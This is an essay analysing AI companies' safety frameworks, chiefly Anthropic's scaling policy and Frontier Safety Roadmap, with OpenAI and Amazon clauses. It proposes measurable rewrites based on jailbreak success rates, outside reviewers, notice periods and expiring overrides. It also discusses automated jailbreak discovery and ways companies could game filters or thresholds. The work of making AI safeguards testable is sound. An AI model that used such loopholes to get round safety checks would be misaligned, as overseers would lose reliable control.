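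Anthropic has come close to doing this. It hopes its recommendations "will become increasingly specific over time", and its threshold for new biological weapons has become more specific. But when it dropped the sixfold safety buffer in October 2024, it called a precise buffer "still an aspirational goal", and its July 2026 policy does not include one.

A company can no longer justify leaving a term vague if somebody has found a workable way to measure it and the company won't use it. The same is true if the company repeats an excuse in version after version of its framework without saying what would make the excuse no longer apply. If a company says in 2024 that the science of testing is immature, it should be able to name a result that would show the science had matured. Otherwise it can repeat the claim in 2028, whatever researchers have discovered.

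The pace of AI development also limits how long a framework can take to mature. Astronomers could spend decades puzzling over Mercury's orbit without harm. But Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that is right, a framework that needs until 2030 to mature will be too late to control the danger it was meant for.

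### Ways to change a rule and still be able to break it

A company can decide in advance what would justify loosening a rule. For example, it could promise to lower its safeguards against biological weapons only if two independent trials found that the model gave novices no measurable help. Lowering them for any other reason would be a breach. A company could get around this by choosing a condition that is almost always true, such as "if scientific understanding changes". It could also amend the condition and then the rule, so the condition needs to be at least as hard to change as the rule.

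A notice period keeps the old rule in force after the company announces a new one. Anthropic can currently publish a change on the day it takes effect. If it had to give 60 days' notice, a model it wanted to release next month would still have to satisfy the old rule. The company could avoid this by announcing changes long before it needed them, or by delaying an awkward finding until the 60 days were up. Changes that tighten a rule shouldn't have to wait, so someone would have to decide whether each change tightens or loosens the rule.

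A change described as a clarification can loosen a commitment. In July 2026, Anthropic said it had "clarified" its deadline for updating the public version of Claude's constitution. The deadline had been 90 days after a relevant internal update, but it is now 90 days after Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new text. If staff rewrote the constitution on January 1 and deployed the first model trained on it on June 1, the deadline would move from April 1 to August 30. The new rule is looser, though it may be more sensible, because the public has little need for a constitution that no model in use has been trained on. Readers can compare the two wordings in *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its old targets.

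Change logs are more useful if they show every change and give a reason that people can check later. By May 2026, Anthropic had published redlines (marked-up copies showing changes) for four small revisions of its policy, but not for version 3.0, which removed the pause commitment. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but a table could clearly show what had happened to each old duty.

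A framework that allows overrides can also be shown to fail if leaders have to publish each override and it expires. For example, a framework might let leaders release a model against the ordinary rule for 30 days if they publish their reasons. By day 31, they must have met the rule or withdrawn the model. Anthropic had a looser version of this for internal models, under a goal it has since retired. Its Responsible Scaling Officer could allow a temporary deployment before an alignment audit was complete, provided that the company finished the audit and sought another approval within "a reasonable period of time". That approval had no clear end date. A fixed deadline would solve this problem, but leaders could still keep renewing the override, so the company should also limit renewals.

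A numerical tolerance works only if the company says how it will measure the number. Suppose a company promises that jailbreaks will succeed less than 1% of the time, and testers succeed twice in 300 attempts. The observed rate is 0.67%, which looks like a pass. But with so few attempts the true rate could be higher, and a one-sided 95% upper limit is about 2.1%. If the company had promised to keep that upper limit below 1%, it would have failed. With only two successes, it would need about 630 attempts to pass. If the company doesn't say before the test which figure counts, it can pick whichever it prefers afterward.

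A promise can be clear and still be too weak. Anthropic has adopted an experimental rule that it will not use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities for 14 days after training it. Using the model on day ten would be a breach, though probably only someone with inside access would see it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the wait hopelessly short. He supposes six more generations of Claude, over which the waits would total 84 days. Anthropic also decides when training has finished and which models advance the frontier.

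The remaining weakness is that the company judges itself. If an outside body decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, it could apply even a vague standard, as a jury does, and a company that ignored the decision would be in breach. The outside body would not always be stricter than the company. METR, for example, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, even though METR thought the models might have crossed the research threshold. A company could also weaken this check by choosing a friendly body, withholding evidence from it or keeping a veto over what it publishes.

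### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Dated public goals are another way to stay flexible, and Anthropic has been trying them since February 2026. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to be a "forcing function", a public target that gets departments with other priorities to work together. The table shows what had happened to its early goals by October 19.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
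| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | April 1 | Two under way by April 2 |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1 | Finished on March 29 |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1 | Declared met on July 8 |
| Complete the first phase of a mock high-security research environment | May 15, later September 30 | Main parts "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
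| Build a prototype of provable inference | September 30 | Built |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty | January 1, 2027 | Declared complete on October 6 |
| Check training data and models against Claude's constitution | October 1 | Partly done, then retired on October 19 |

This is a fairly good record, but Anthropic assigned all the grades itself. The jailbreak result is the most convincing because Anthropic compared its system with work by outsiders. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's filters, the automated system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" beforehand that it would succeed. However, the comparison Anthropic describes used only its biological-weapons filters, although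 the goal also covered chemical weapons.

Anthropic postponed the first phase of the mock research environment ten days before it was due. It said it wanted to put the resources into a broader security upgrade and had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it was planning to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The two statements may not conflict, since running a model in isolation is easier than doing all of a company's research that way. But because Anthropic had published its reasons, readers could ask whether they still held.

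The constitution goal is the clearest shortfall. Anthropic had promised to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly, but admitted that it tested them less extensively than it intended. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date, saying it wanted to think about which alignment goals were most effective. Because Anthropic lists the goal as "retired", a reader who counted the goals labelled as missed would find none. However, Anthropic would breach its own policy if it left this shortfall out of the next Risk Report.

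Some goals are almost impossible to miss. After finishing the report on customers' data, Anthropic had to set a new goal within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't, and it chose the announcement. By January 15, 2027, it must publish a proposal for how governments could target the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to, so it would fail only if it did neither. A goal due on December 15 is firmer because it requires a proposal on how governments can support evaluators working inside AI companies.

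An outside grader would help, as would a rule that every goal is eventually marked as met, late, missed or dropped. Anthropic could also replace phrases like "moderate confidence" with percentages. If it gave ten goals a 70% chance each, readers should expect it to meet about seven. If it repeatedly met all ten, they could conclude that it was choosing easier goals than it claimed.

### Three clauses and how to rewrite them

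The same methods can improve existing clauses. The OpenAI and Amazon wording in the table comes from the Frontier Model Forum's account of how companies decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

| Clause | What would break it | Who could see this | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will maintain "equally or more robust measures" against biological and chemical misuse | Letting its protections become weaker | Staff with the relevant records, and the public if Anthropic discloses it | Anthropic | The board hears promptly if the company confirms a breach and a material safety risk |
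| OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the associated risk" | Releasing a model that leaders believe has inadequate safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group and the board, if they learn what leaders believed | OpenAI's chief executive | The board can reverse the decision |
| Amazon's safeguards must "appropriately mitigate the risks", for example by preventing "reliable elicitation" of a dangerous ability | Releasing a model that Amazon believes has inadequate safeguards | Outsiders could see a safeguard fail, but not what Amazon believed | Amazon | The clause sets no consequence |

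The contractor incident shows what is wrong with Anthropic's clause. Somebody could argue that Anthropic broke it, because 133 million exchanges took place without the filters it had promised to maintain. Anthropic could answer that it had never counted those platforms among the places it protected, so it had not weakened anything. It thinks the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it did change its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". A clearer clause might read as follows, with figures that are only illustrative:

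> On each platform where people outside Anthropic can use a covered model, filters will screen at least 99.9% of exchanges every month, apart from exemptions an outside reviewer has approved. Anthropic may replace the filters with any measure that stops at least as many attacks in a test run by that reviewer. It will publish any shortfall within 30 days of discovering it.

The contractor platforms would have broken this rule whether or not anyone had thought of them as a risk. The limit has to apply to each platform separately. If it were an average across the whole company, 133 million unfiltered exchanges would be acceptable as long as there were at least 133 billion exchanges in total. Anthropic could still develop a better protection, but it would have to show that it was better before switching. It could try to get round the clause with filters that screened everything but blocked very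 little, so the reviewer should test the existing filters too.

OpenAI's clause needs a result that its leaders cannot simply declare sufficient:

> Before final testing, OpenAI will publish the highest jailbreak success rate it will accept for the model and how an outside team will measure that rate. If the measured rate is higher, OpenAI will not release the model unless the chief executive publishes the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the reasons for overriding the limit. An override lasts 30 days, and only the board may renew it, and only once. Safeguards must also sufficiently minimise the associated risk.

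OpenAI could choose a new limit for each model, so the number would not go out of date. It would be in breach if it released a model above the limit without publishing an override, or kept the model available after the override expired. It could set a very generous limit, but customers and legislators could compare it with the previous model's. The old standard stays in the last sentence because jailbreaks are only one danger. A model with excellent filters could still be easy to steal, and OpenAI should not be able to release it just because it passed the jailbreak test.

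Amazon's clause already contains the beginnings of a test, but it doesn't define "reliable" and offers it only as an example. It also concerns the decision to release, so a jailbreak that somebody discovered a month later would not necessarily break it. Amazon could write:

> An attack is reliable if it obtains usable answers to at least half of a set of questions chosen by an outside body. If somebody reports a reliable attack on a released model, Amazon will stop it from working within 30 days or withdraw access to the model. Amazon may change these figures once a year, with 60 days' notice and a published reason.

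Anyone who found a jailbreak could then trigger the deadline, and Amazon could choose how to fix the problem. Amazon might block only the exact wording in the report, so the outside body should retest with variations of the attack. It should also use many questions. With only ten, an attack that works 60% of the time would, by chance, succeed fewer than five times in about one test in six, and Amazon could then dismiss a genuine report.
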